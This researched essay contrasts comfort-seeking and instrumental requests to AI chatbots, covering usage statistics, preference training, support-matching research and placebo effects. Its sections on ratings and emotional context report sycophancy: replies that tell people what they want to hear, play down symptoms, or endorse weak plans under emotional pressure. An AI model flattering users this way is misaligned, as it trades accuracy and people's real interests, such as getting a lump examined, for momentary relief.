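# Comfort-seeking and instrumental requests to AI: when feeling better is the benefit

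## Two kinds of request and what counts as success

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly for practical tasks, like looking something up or drafting an email. Some also turn to them for reassurance, company, or support after a death. Practical help can be judged by its results. Success is harder to define for the second kind of request, because feeling better is at least part of what the person wants. This difference matters for judging whether these conversations do people any good. It also matters for how companies build chatbots, since developers use people's reactions to replies to decide which replies a chatbot should produce more often.

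A widow might write to a chatbot at three in the morning because the house is quiet. She wants to feel less alone, not to look anything up. If she does feel less alone when she puts the phone down, and perhaps gets back to sleep, the reply has done most of what she wanted. She is the best judge of how she felt that night, and no document or test could overrule her, but that doesn't settle how she feels a month later.

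When a man asks a chatbot for the deadline on his visa application, the reply succeeds only if it matches the immigration authority's rules. He may be relieved to read that he has six weeks, but if he really has two, the relief does him no good, and he may only learn of the mistake when the authority refuses his application.

A woman has found a lump in her breast and asks a chatbot to tell her it is nothing. The chatbot cannot examine her. Most breast lumps are not cancer, so a confident "it's nothing" would usually be right and would probably calm her. It would still be a bad reply if, once calm, she never had the lump examined. A prompt visit to a doctor would be the evidence that a reply worked. A reply that also made the wait less frightening would be better still.

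The widow's message is a comfort-seeking request because her own feeling is the goal, so feeling better is success or a large part of it. The man's request is instrumental, meaning that its success depends on a checkable result outside his feelings. The woman's request is mixed, which means that the person wants both comfort and an outside result or, as in her case, seeks one while needing the other. For all of them, relief means feeling better during or soon after the conversation.

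The widow's relief is part of the benefit itself, whereas the man's is only a sign of a benefit. He is relieved because he believes he has the right date, but if he were good at telling a right date from a wrong one, he would not have asked. For the woman with the lump, relief can be misleading. A flat denial soothes her most, but it also removes some of the fear that would have taken her to a clinic.

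Even for the widow, feeling better when the chat ends may not be enough to count as success. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot*, the physician and researcher Eric Topol calls very short-term relief of anxiety, stress or depression the wrong target and asks for durable benefits. That standard is reasonable for a treatment but less obviously right for company at night, since people value a friend's phone call for the company without expecting it to cure anything.

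People who seek comfort also want more than soothing. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Their most common reason, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many had someone they could have talked to but did not want to burden. When asked about the qualities of a reply, 88% rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations very or extremely important. Emotional warmth ranked last of seven qualities, though it still averaged 4 out of 5. The qualities people endorse in a questionnaire may not be the ones that calm them when they are distressed, but false comfort would still fail many of these people by their own standards.

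Mixed requests may well be more common than pure ones. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, asked 1,090 people in China how much emotional support, companionship, information and practical help they got from AI, then clustered them into five groups. The largest group, 378 people, scored highest on emotional support and companionship and above average on information and practical help. The clusters are exploratory, and they group people rather than requests, so someone in the largest group might seek company and practical help in separate requests.

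In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding argument about single conversations. They argue that emotional support usually comes up during a task. For example, someone drafting a tense email starts venting about a colleague, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor's appointment lets slip how frightened they are. The patient's situation is similar to that of the woman with the lump.

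### How common such requests are

Published figures run from about 2% to well over a third, and most of the spread comes from what each one counts.

The low figures come from companies, which can classify conversations directly. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classifies 2.9% of roughly 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges motivated by an emotional or psychological need. These include advice about other people, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. Most of the 2.9% is advice and coaching. Companionship and roleplay together make up less than 0.5% of all conversations, so the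 figure people usually quote for cases like the widow's mostly covers other uses.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, meaning the person asked what they specifically should do in their own life, most often about health (27%) or career (26%). This is about twice the earlier figure, but it does not show a doubling because it counts a different kind of request. The count leaves out requests for objective information, such as the one about the visa deadline. It would also miss the widow, who is not asking what to do. It would include the woman with the lump if she asked whether to see a doctor, but perhaps not if she asked only to hear that it was nothing.

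Chatterji and colleagues have another category, "expressing", that is closer to the widow's case. They put 11% of ChatGPT messages in it, defining these as messages in which the user voices views or feelings and seeks neither information nor action. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage statistics, still uses this definition. But the category includes views of any sort, so it can't be used to count people looking for comfort.

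Surveys of people give much higher numbers. Stade, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, found that 24% of the US adults they surveyed used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. That is a share of everyone surveyed, though some writers, including Shi and colleagues, report it as a quarter of users. Stade and colleagues thought their sample contained too many early adopters of technology. After correcting for that, they estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults use chatbots this way, only 5% or 6% of the adult population.

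*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, taken before a four-week trial of conversations with AI. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

The newest US figures are lower than the familiar figure of a quarter. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, while 42% use them to search for information. These figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey in full and reports that only about half of US adults use chatbots, so the 10% who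 use them for emotional support or advice are about a fifth of users.

The largest gap, between company counts and surveys, arises mostly because companies count conversations and surveys count people. Suppose every user of a chatbot held a hundred conversations a year and three of them were about loneliness. The company would report that 3% of conversations were about loneliness, while a survey that asked about the past year would find that 100% of users had talked about it. Company counts probably also miss some requests for comfort, because a classifier that looks for the main purpose of a conversation may file the frightened patient's list of questions under health.

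Question wording explains some of the difference between the surveys' results. Pew finished its interviews on February 23, 2026, and KFF, a health research organization, began its own the next day. KFF asked about "mental health or emotional well-being", a broader phrase than Pew's, and its figure was 16% of US adults.

*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review that includes the KFF result, estimates that 27% of AI users turn to it for such support, based on reports that range from 3% to 70%. (The 3% seems to be the share of conversations reported by Anthropic, not a share of users.) Polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while polls that did not, or gave no procedure, averaged 36%. The two sets of polls also differ in other ways, but Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that bots may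 produce 30–50% of the answers to online surveys like these.

Reported rates of use also vary with who is surveyed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 40% of a class of first-year applied psychology students had some experience of such use, while an earlier study of 428 US students in 2024 found 5%.

The most defensible current range for the United States is 10% to 16% of adults. None of these surveys separates the widow from the woman with the lump, because both would answer yes.

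### Ratings and preference training

A user rating is a person's judgment of a reply or a conversation. People most often give one by pressing a thumbs up or thumbs down button below the reply. Pressing either button on Claude also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Developers also show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. Both kinds of judgment take seconds and usually come right after reading, before the man has filed his application or the woman has seen a doctor.

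Chatterji and colleagues explain that developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjust it to give good replies. One common way to adjust it is preference training. Developers collect judgments of replies, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use it to grade the chatbot's replies, millions if needed. Training gradually shifts the chatbot's settings toward replies that earn high grades. A grader can also use written principles. For its recent models, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

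When the correct answer to a request is known, developers can score the chatbot's reply against it, whatever anyone thought of the reply. That would work for visa deadlines, given an accurate list of them. It cannot work for the widow, because no list of correct answers to her message exists, so developers have to rely on some human reaction or a model's imitation of one.

A thumbs-up looks the same whatever the reason for it. The widow gives one because she has already benefited, the man because he believes the date is right, and the woman perhaps because she felt the relief that kept her at home. A grader trained on many ratings like hers would favor replies that play down symptoms. This is a form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude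 for personal guidance.

People can also approve of chatbots overall despite serious faults. Of the 202 people whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 75% often or very often found their conversations helpful or relieving. Yet 54% had at some point encountered a chatbot that encouraged or normalized a harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief.

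A developer who wants to learn from ratings therefore has to answer three questions. Does relief count as a real benefit, even when it depends on what the person believes about the reply or whatever wrote it? When does relief do harm by replacing an examination, a phone call or some other step the person needed? And what can a rating show about a reply when the rater may have wanted comfort, a correct answer, or both?

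## Working out which kind of help a person wants

The answers to all three questions depend on what the person wants, and people often don't say. A woman who writes, "My manager tore my report apart in front of everyone," may want to know how to respond, or may just want someone to agree that the manager treated her badly. A friend could judge from her voice, her history with this manager and how she usually takes advice. A chatbot has only her message and any record of earlier conversations.

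The text contains clues about what the person wants. *When support is needed*, a study of an online forum for people with alcohol use disorder, distinguishes direct questions from self-disclosure. Someone who asks a question fairly clearly wants information. When people only describe what they are going through, readers have to infer what they need, and the same story might call for advice, compassion or both. People who share painful feelings report wanting validation and comfort, so sympathy is a reasonable first guess for the woman with the manager.

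### Matching support to the problem

Psychologists have often started from the person's problem rather than the wording of their request. In 1990 Carolyn Cutrona proposed that different stressful events call for different kinds of support, an idea known as optimal matching. She developed it with Daniel Russell, and *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults* describes their two broad types of support. "Action-facilitating" support, such as advice or practical help, can remove the source of the stress. "Nurturant" support, such as sympathy or a sense of belonging, helps the person bear it. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, the theory predicts that support will help people cope only to the extent that it matches the demands of the situation.

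The usual rule is to choose the kind of help based on whether the person can change the situation. The man with the visa application can still file on time, so he needs information. The widow cannot undo her loss, so she needs comfort. The woman with the lump cannot control whether it is cancer, but she has a good deal of control over how soon a doctor examines it, so the rule supports both comfort and information.

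People in the same situation can also want different kinds of help. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2001 that the right way to console someone depends on that person's goal. After losing a job, one person may want help with a résumé and another may want sympathy, and a listener who knew only about the job loss couldn't tell which.

Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021), in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, tested whether a person's emotion is a better guide. Advice should suit anxiety, which usually concerns a threat that someone might still prevent, while emotional support should be better for sadness, which usually follows a loss that nobody can reverse. They asked 100 US adults who wanted support to write about one current event that made them anxious and one that made them sad. Each person rated how helpful advice and emotional support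 would be, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Another 88 people, acting as helpers, each read one person's two accounts and gave their own ratings.

| Who rated | Advice | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| People describing an anxious event | 7.05 | 6.93 |
| Helpers reading about an anxious event | 7.91 | 6.78 |
| People describing a sad event | 6.43 | 7.11 |
| Helpers reading about a sad event | 6.68 | 7.99 |

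The helpers thought advice was clearly better for anxiety and emotional support was clearly better for sadness. The people with the problems also preferred emotional support for sadness, though less strongly, but they rated the two almost equally for anxiety. Some of this difference may come from which accounts were chosen, since the helpers read accounts from only 20 people. If the difference is real, a listener who notices anxiety and goes straight to advice is more confident that advice is the better choice than the anxious person is.

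Those ratings were predictions about help not yet given. In a second experiment, trained helpers wrote replies that aimed either to change the situation or to help the person see it differently. After adjusting for differences in people's social and emotional traits, Shu and colleagues found that recipients did consider different approaches helpful for anxiety and for sadness.

In a pilot for the first experiment, the researchers asked each person for a single event that had caused either anxiety or sadness, but people tended to describe events that had caused both about equally. The researchers therefore asked everyone in the experiment for one event of each type. This detail matters more for chatbots than the experiment's averages do, because people don't sort their troubles this way before writing to one.

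Practical help can also be comforting in itself. *An online survey of encouragement strategies for older adults' daily worries* compared encouragement from a person with encouragement from a conversational robot. When the speaker was a person, offers of specific action ranked highest not only for physical worries, roughly as optimal matching predicts, but also for psychological ones. The researchers suggest, after seeing the results, that saying "I can help you" also shows that the speaker cares. It is unclear whether the same words from a chatbot would mean as much.

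Someone who correctly guesses what a person wants may still not know what will help. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) had some people disclose a stressful event by expressing their feelings and others by rethinking what had happened. Each person then received a sympathetic reply, a reply that offered a new way of looking at the event, or no reply. Among those who had expressed their feelings, only the replies that offered a new way of looking at the event reduced distress. People liked the sympathetic replies, but these relieved distress no better than getting no reply.

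### When the need changes during a conversation

Optimal matching assumes that a listener can identify the problem before replying, but in a chatbot conversation the need may appear only after several messages. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a person who asks for help with an apology text after a fight with a partner, then reveals how guilty they feel.

The kind of help a person wants can change during a conversation, so a label based on the first message can become wrong. A man might ask a chatbot for a two- or three-sentence apology that doesn't sound defensive. This is an instrumental request, and a good reply is a good draft. After reading it he writes, "I don't know why I said it. I do this every time." He may now want to talk about the guilt, but a chatbot that still treats the conversation as a writing task will produce another draft. Ten minutes later he may want a shorter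 version of the text, which would make his request instrumental again.

Asking the man at the start what kind of help he wanted would not have solved this. Shi and colleagues stress that people in such conversations may not have intended to seek emotional support, so he would have answered, honestly, that he wanted help with a text. They propose that regulators require AI systems to notify users when a conversation moves from a task into emotional support, partly because they worry that such exchanges gradually shift people's preferences from human support to AI. The system would first have to detect the change, though, and a notice that arrived just after the man admitted his guilt could feel like a rebuff.

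Researchers can at least classify each message separately. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) used three language models to judge whether a user was seeking emotional support or comfort. It had them classify only the final message, with earlier ones as context. The man's first message could therefore get a "no" and his second a "yes".

The examples in those instructions are easy, such as a user who says they are feeling down and asks for help to feel better. The instructions also let a model answer "no" when a message is extremely short and gives too little information. If the widow wrote only "can't sleep again", the model might well answer "no". For the woman with the lump, it would probably answer "yes", which is correct but doesn't record that she also needs an examination. Using three models guards against the quirks of each, but it can't identify a need that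 the user hasn't stated.

A chatbot that misses the emotional side of a message is likely to offer solutions too early. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advised simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. In a crisis like this, good practice is to listen and steady the person before giving information. All four models wrote at length, took up more of the conversation than the caregiver did, and began solving problems before exploring the situation. These models are well behind today's best, another AI model judged the conversations, and no real caregivers took part.

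The same study gives some idea of how much a model can infer about a person from a transcript. The researchers gave each simulated caregiver a psychological profile covering traits such as resilience and coping style. Four models then scored each trait from the conversation alone. When GPT-4.1 played the caregivers, the average score fell in the correct band (low, medium or high) 63% of the time. The figure was still 53% when the researchers left the profile out of the caregivers' instructions, so much of the accuracy must have come from the scenario and from details such as age. Including the profile made a larger difference to the correlation between the scores and the intended profiles, which rose from 0.41 to 0.78.

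These figures are about lasting traits, not what someone wants from a particular message. But one of the traits is relevant to both. Reactance is a person's tendency to resist being told what to do, which would be useful to know before giving advice. A single model's judgment was least reliable on this trait, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 for broad personality traits.

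A user's emotion can also change the substance of a chatbot's answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on invented users who were about to make a decision on weak evidence. One was a 29-year-old office worker who planned to quit and write full-time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. The researchers kept the facts the same and varied only how much emotion the user expressed. Emotional wording made five of the six models, including expensive flagship models, more likely to endorse the decision. The sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change.

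The prompts for this experiment include the line "Just tell me it'll be fine," which is nearly what the woman with the lump asks for. The line is good evidence that the office worker wants reassurance, but it doesn't affect whether $75 a month will cover the rent. A reply can reasonably be gentler because of it, but the assessment of the plan should stay the same. The experiment measured what the models endorsed, not what happened to anyone who followed their advice, so the size of any real harm is unknown.

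### What Anthropic wants Claude to consider

Developers can also write down how they want a chatbot to interpret requests. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, lists five things for Claude to pay attention to: immediate desires, final goals, background desiderata, autonomy and wellbeing. Most of Anthropic's examples are requests to fix computer code, but the list also fits the woman with the lump.

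When a woman asks Claude about a lump, her immediate desire is to hear that it is nothing. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret such desires neither too literally nor too liberally. A flat "it's nothing" would be too literal, and an unrequested guide to cancer treatment would be too liberal. Her final goal is the deeper reason for the request, presumably to be healthy and to stop being afraid. Her background desiderata, the standards she expects a reply to meet without thinking to mention them, might include plain language and no survival statistics.

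Autonomy means a person makes the decisions about their own life. Claude can urge them to see a doctor, but they decide whether to go. Wellbeing means giving weight to their long-term flourishing as well as to what they want right now, and Anthropic adds that Claude should do this without being paternalistic or dishonest.

Only her immediate desire favors flatly denying that the lump is cancer, and honesty rules that out because Claude has not examined her. Her final goal and her wellbeing both favor a prompt appointment. To respect all five, Claude might tell her that most breast lumps are not cancer, that nobody can tell from a description whether hers is, and that a doctor should look at it soon. Claude might then offer to explain what happens at the appointment, which would also help with her fear.

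Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, balance the five considerations, and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It does not rank or weight the five. This fits the company's general preference for judgment over rules. It fears, for example, that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic came up, even when that was not in the person's interest, might teach Claude to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. Under such a rule, Claude would give the widow the name of a grief counselor at three in the morning, when she wanted company. The woman with the lump should see a professional, but because of the lump rather than her distress.

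The right reply also depends on which product the person is using. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, and Anthropic says Claude should generally follow an instruction such as "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested." A visa service could have Claude answer the man's question about the deadline but decline to discuss his fear of losing his home. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the document, so the five considerations are better evidence of what the company intends than of what Claude does.

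### Asking or guessing

Anthropic says to ask when a request is ambiguous, but doesn't specify how ambiguous it has to be. That depends on how bad each mistake would be, as a small example with invented numbers can show.

Let *p* be the chance that a person wants comfort, and 1 − *p* the chance that they need practical help. Advice does 2 units of harm if the person wanted comfort, because they may feel that nobody listened. Comfort alone does 6 units if they needed help, because the problem is still there. Asking which they want does 1 unit either way, because of the delay and awkwardness. The right kind of reply does no harm.

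The average loss is then 2*p* from advising and 6(1 − *p*) from only comforting, compared with 1 from asking. Asking is therefore better than advising when *p* is above 0.5, and better than only comforting when *p* is below 5/6 (about 0.83). Between those two values, asking is the best choice.

| Chance that comfort is wanted | Cost of advising | Cost of only comforting | Cost of asking | Best choice |
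|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 1 | Advise |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1 | Comfort |

In the middle row, the person is more than twice as likely to want comfort as advice, but advice would still be the better guess if asking were impossible. Withholding needed help is three times as bad as giving unwanted advice, so comfort is the better guess only when *p* is above 0.75.

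A sensible starting value for *p* depends on the person. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 148 undergraduates about the kind of chatbot they would want for a personal problem. Many preferred a chatbot that acted like a friend, or an ordinary commercial chatbot, over one that acted like a coach, but preferences varied with students' well-being and their trust in AI. Kumar and colleagues also caution that giving people what they want is not the same as improving their well-being.

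The example assumes that people answer the question correctly. In *The Desired Response*, an online discussion of whether to ask people if they want advice or sympathy, one commenter objects that people often don't know what they are looking for, though the question might prompt them to work it out. If more than one in six people in each group answer wrongly and get the wrong reply as a result, asking is no longer the best choice at any value of *p*.

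The woman with the lump poses a different problem, because she would truthfully answer that she wants comfort, and that wouldn't reveal what she needs. The harm from only comforting her is also far greater than 6. If it were 60, comfort alone would beat asking only when *p* was above 0.98, and even then the calculation would rely on an answer that gives no information about the lump. Asking "Has a doctor looked at it?" would be much more useful than asking "Do you want advice or reassurance?"

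Some questions have little downside because they are comforting in themselves. Brant Burleson, a communication researcher, told Purdue News that unsolicited advice is a poor way to comfort someone and that people should listen and ask things like "How are you feeling?" A question like this lets the person say more, which often reveals what they want without making them choose from a list of options.

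The example also leaves out the option of giving both comfort and advice. Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested whether the order matters. 572 American and 540 Chinese students each read a conversation and imagined that a friend was advising them about a failed exam or an underpaid job. The quality of the advice was the same in every conversation, but the friend might offer emotional support or ask about the problem before the advice, afterward or not at all.

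On a 7-point scale, students rated the advice 5.74 when it followed emotional support, 5.49 when it came before the support and 5.15 when there was no support. They also said they were more likely to act on advice that followed support. They rated advice 5.76 when it followed questions about the problem and 5.21 without them. The best order was support, then questions, then advice. The differences are modest. The students were imagining a friend, and problems less serious than a lump. The characters in the conversations had made it clear that they didn't know what to do, so the results may not apply to someone who never wanted advice.

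Feng's results suggest that offering comfort doesn't have to mean giving less practical help, and may even make people more willing to accept that help. Suppose that a combined reply in the example has a penalty of 0.5 whichever kind of help the person wanted, because part of it isn't what they wanted. It would then always be better than asking, and it would be the best choice whenever *p* was between 0.25 and about 0.92. A chatbot would need to ask only when its advice depended on the answer, such as when it doesn't know whether a doctor has seen the lump.

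The drawback of a combined reply won't always be that small. Feng's students read a conversation in which support, questions and advice came one after another, whereas a chatbot can put all of them into one long message. Fonseca and colleagues point out that people under acute stress can take in only a little at a time. For someone who has just heard that their mother has dementia, the drawback of a page of sympathy, questions and plans could easily be greater than 1, and a single short question would be better.

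## What makes people feel better after a chatbot replies

Suppose a chatbot correctly guesses that the widow wants company and replies kindly, and twenty minutes later she feels better. The reply may not have caused all of the improvement. People tend to write when they feel worst, so she might have felt somewhat better by then anyway. Describing her night may have helped, regardless of the reply. The reply itself may have helped by making her feel heard or by offering a new way to see her situation. Her beliefs about the chatbot may also have helped, for example if she thought it was wise or would never judge her.

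Nobody, including the widow, can separate these four components by looking at one person's evening, but researchers can estimate them by randomly assigning people to groups that differ in one respect at a time. In the following example, with invented numbers, several hundred people rate how they feel on a 100-point scale at the start and end of the same half hour.

| What people get | Average gain (invented) |
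|---|---|
| No conversation | 4 |
| A neutral chat with AI, about hobbies for example | 7 |
| A supportive reply, labeled as AI | 9 |
| The same supportive reply, labeled as a person's | 10 |

Here, 4 of the 10 points are recovery that would have happened anyway. A neutral chat adds 3, which is the effect of any attentive conversation. The content of the supportive reply adds 2, and believing that a person wrote it adds 1.

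The same chatbot can therefore look impressive or nearly useless, depending on what its effect is compared with. Researchers would correctly report a gain of 9 points if they only measured people before and after the AI-labeled reply, 5 points if they compared it with no conversation, and 2 points if they compared it with a neutral chat.

The subtraction works only if the groups differ in just one respect. People in the neutral chat must also know that they are talking to AI, or the 2 points would mix the effects of content and belief. Belief-dependent relief is the part of relief that would shrink if the person's beliefs about the reply or its source changed. The final point doesn't capture all of it, because people who know that AI wrote a reply still have beliefs about AI. The components may also interact. For example, an AI label probably reduces the relief from "I know how much this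 hurts" more than the relief from a breathing exercise.

### Recovery and attention

The simplest trials compare a chatbot with a waiting list. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) describes one from Dartmouth College, in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among people who used a chatbot than among people on a waiting list. Ordinary recovery can't explain that difference. But the people on the waiting list had no conversation, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot's therapy techniques mattered.

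*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies of adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations more than control conditions did. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Pooling the studies doesn't show how much of this effect came from attention, content or belief.

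*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a pilot trial that assigned Afghan women to an hour with GPT-4, an hour with a "supportive listener" chatbot, or a waiting list. Comparing the listener with the waiting list estimates the effect of attention, and comparing GPT-4 with the listener estimates what GPT-4's content adds. With only about 20 women in each chat group, though, the trial could reliably detect only large differences.

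Several trials have used ELIZA as the second chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote this program in 1966 to imitate a style of counseling in which the counselor mostly reflects back what the client says. ELIZA applies simple rules to the user's words to produce a question that keeps the conversation going. Users can describe their problem and get a reply, but the program understands almost nothing.

Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, assigned 112 people over 50 to ELIZA or to MYLO, a program whose questions follow a particular method of therapy. Everyone had a current problem that distressed them. The 94 who answered every questionnaire gave these average ratings, all from 0 to 10:

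| Program | Distress before | Distress right after | Distress two weeks later | Helpfulness right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 6.02 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 1.43 |
| MYLO | 6.17 | 3.68 | 3.21 | 2.94 |

People who used ELIZA found it almost useless, yet their distress fell by about a quarter. MYLO's users reported a larger drop, but the difference between the programs was statistically significant only at two weeks, and barely. Two earlier trials, with 48 and 213 students, also found that people considered MYLO more helpful, but found no difference in the programs' effects on depression, anxiety or stress.

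Attention may have helped ELIZA's users, but Bennion and colleagues had no untreated group, so they couldn't tell how much of the distress would have faded anyway. Another of their results suggests that people's answers can improve without much change in their lives. On a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress over the previous week, the average total for ELIZA's users fell from 28.5 before the conversation to 20.6 right after it. They had 24 hours to log in and then talked for about 15 minutes, so they were describing nearly the same week both times. Either they remembered the week differently once they felt better, or they answered the questions differently the second time.

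Eltahawy and colleagues (2023) compared ELIZA, Woebot (an app based on cognitive behavioral therapy), a journaling app, and reading material about depression. According to Mad in America, an outlet critical of psychiatry, the students improved on average over two weeks, and the researchers detected no difference among the four groups. Only 65 people finished, with 14 to 18 in each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Woebot's content adds nothing, but it does show that improvement over two weeks proves little without a comparison group.

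In a newer trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than questionnaires alone did, but the two did not differ significantly on any outcome. This suggests that the therapeutic design added little. Because ChatGPT also offers sympathy and advice, the trial doesn't show how much the content of the replies contributed.

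Disclosing feelings may account for some of the benefit. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation. They benefited emotionally and psychologically whether they believed they were talking to a person or to AI.

### What the words of a reply add

The content of a reply can still matter. In Batenburg and Das's experiment, people who had expressed their feelings then needed a new perspective more than sympathy. Research on AI replies has often focused on whether people feel heard, meaning understood, validated and valued. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe an emotionally difficult situation and gave them a reply from either Bing Chat or a person. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did,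 and the AI was also better at detecting their emotions.

*Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports a similar advantage for AI replies about verbal harassment. People's average score for feeling heard was 5.43 after AI replies, 4.15 after replies from human experts and 4.39 after replies from non-experts. They also felt more able to cope after AI replies (5.45, against 3.83 and 3.96), which is closer to relief than a rating of empathy is. Comparisons like this show that AI replies can do better than replies from the people they were compared with, but not whether warmth, length, a new perspective or something else helped.

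To separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote it, researchers have to vary the two independently. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, collected 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Regardless of who had written the advice, they told some readers it came from people, told others it came from AI, and told a third group nothing about its source.

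In the first experiment, 641 readers rated the overall quality of GPT-4's advice at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for human advice, and GPT-4 kept this advantage however the advice was labeled. Readers also rated GPT-4's advice higher for understanding the friend's feelings and for motivation to help, but ratings of how much the author seemed to share those feelings did not differ significantly. The readers were judging advice meant for someone else, so the experiment measured how much they approved of it, not whether it made anyone feel better.

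### The placebo effect

Medical researchers studied the influence of belief long before chatbots became common. A placebo is a simulated treatment, such as a pill with no drug in it. The placebo effect is improvement that comes from expectation and the setting of care rather than the specific content of a treatment. It is smaller than the total improvement after a placebo. For example, someone who takes a sugar pill for a cold will probably be better in a week, mostly because colds clear up on their own. Measuring the placebo effect therefore requires a group that gets no treatment, which most trials lack.

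*Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of 46 people with mild to moderate asthma, all of whom had responded to albuterol, a drug that opens the airways. Each person was due to receive an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment three times each, in random order, over 12 visits. Neither patients nor staff knew which inhaler contained the drug.

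Over the next two hours, the researchers repeatedly measured how much air the patient could force out in one second. This outcome is objective because they could measure it without asking how the patient felt. They also asked the patient how much their symptoms had improved, from not at all to completely, which is a subjective outcome. Of the 46 patients, 39 completed the trial.

| Condition | Average improvement in lung function | Average improvement patients reported |
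|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 21% |

Only albuterol clearly improved breathing. The placebos helped the lungs no more than sitting in the clinic for two hours and taking breathing tests without treatment. Yet patients reported about as much relief from the placebos as from albuterol, and more than twice as much as they reported without treatment. Most believed they had received a real treatment, including 66% after the placebo inhaler and 85% after sham acupuncture.

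Patients reported 21 points of improvement without any treatment. The placebo inhaler added 24 points, and the drug itself added 5 more, which could be due to chance. The 21 points include more than natural recovery, because patients received attention from staff and took repeated breathing tests even on no-treatment visits.

The trial has several weaknesses. The researchers devised their own symptom scale, which could not record worsening, and they didn't ask about symptoms before each treatment. Patients also knew when they had received no treatment, so some may have reported more relief after a placebo to please the staff. Wechsler and colleagues consider this unlikely because patients reported some improvement when they had received nothing. But patients may feel more obliged to report improvement after someone has treated them.

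But other evidence supports the main finding. Wechsler and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, which found that, compared with no treatment, placebos had no significant effect on objective outcomes across many conditions but did improve subjective ones such as pain. In another trial, with 610 asthma patients, an optimistic description of the treatment made people on a placebo feel better but did not improve their objective results. It made no difference to people taking the real drug. The relief need not be imaginary, because in laboratory studies placebos have changed brain activity and the levels of chemicals that affect symptoms.

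If chatbots have similar effects, they could help the widow but not the man with the visa application, because his expectations won't change the deadline.

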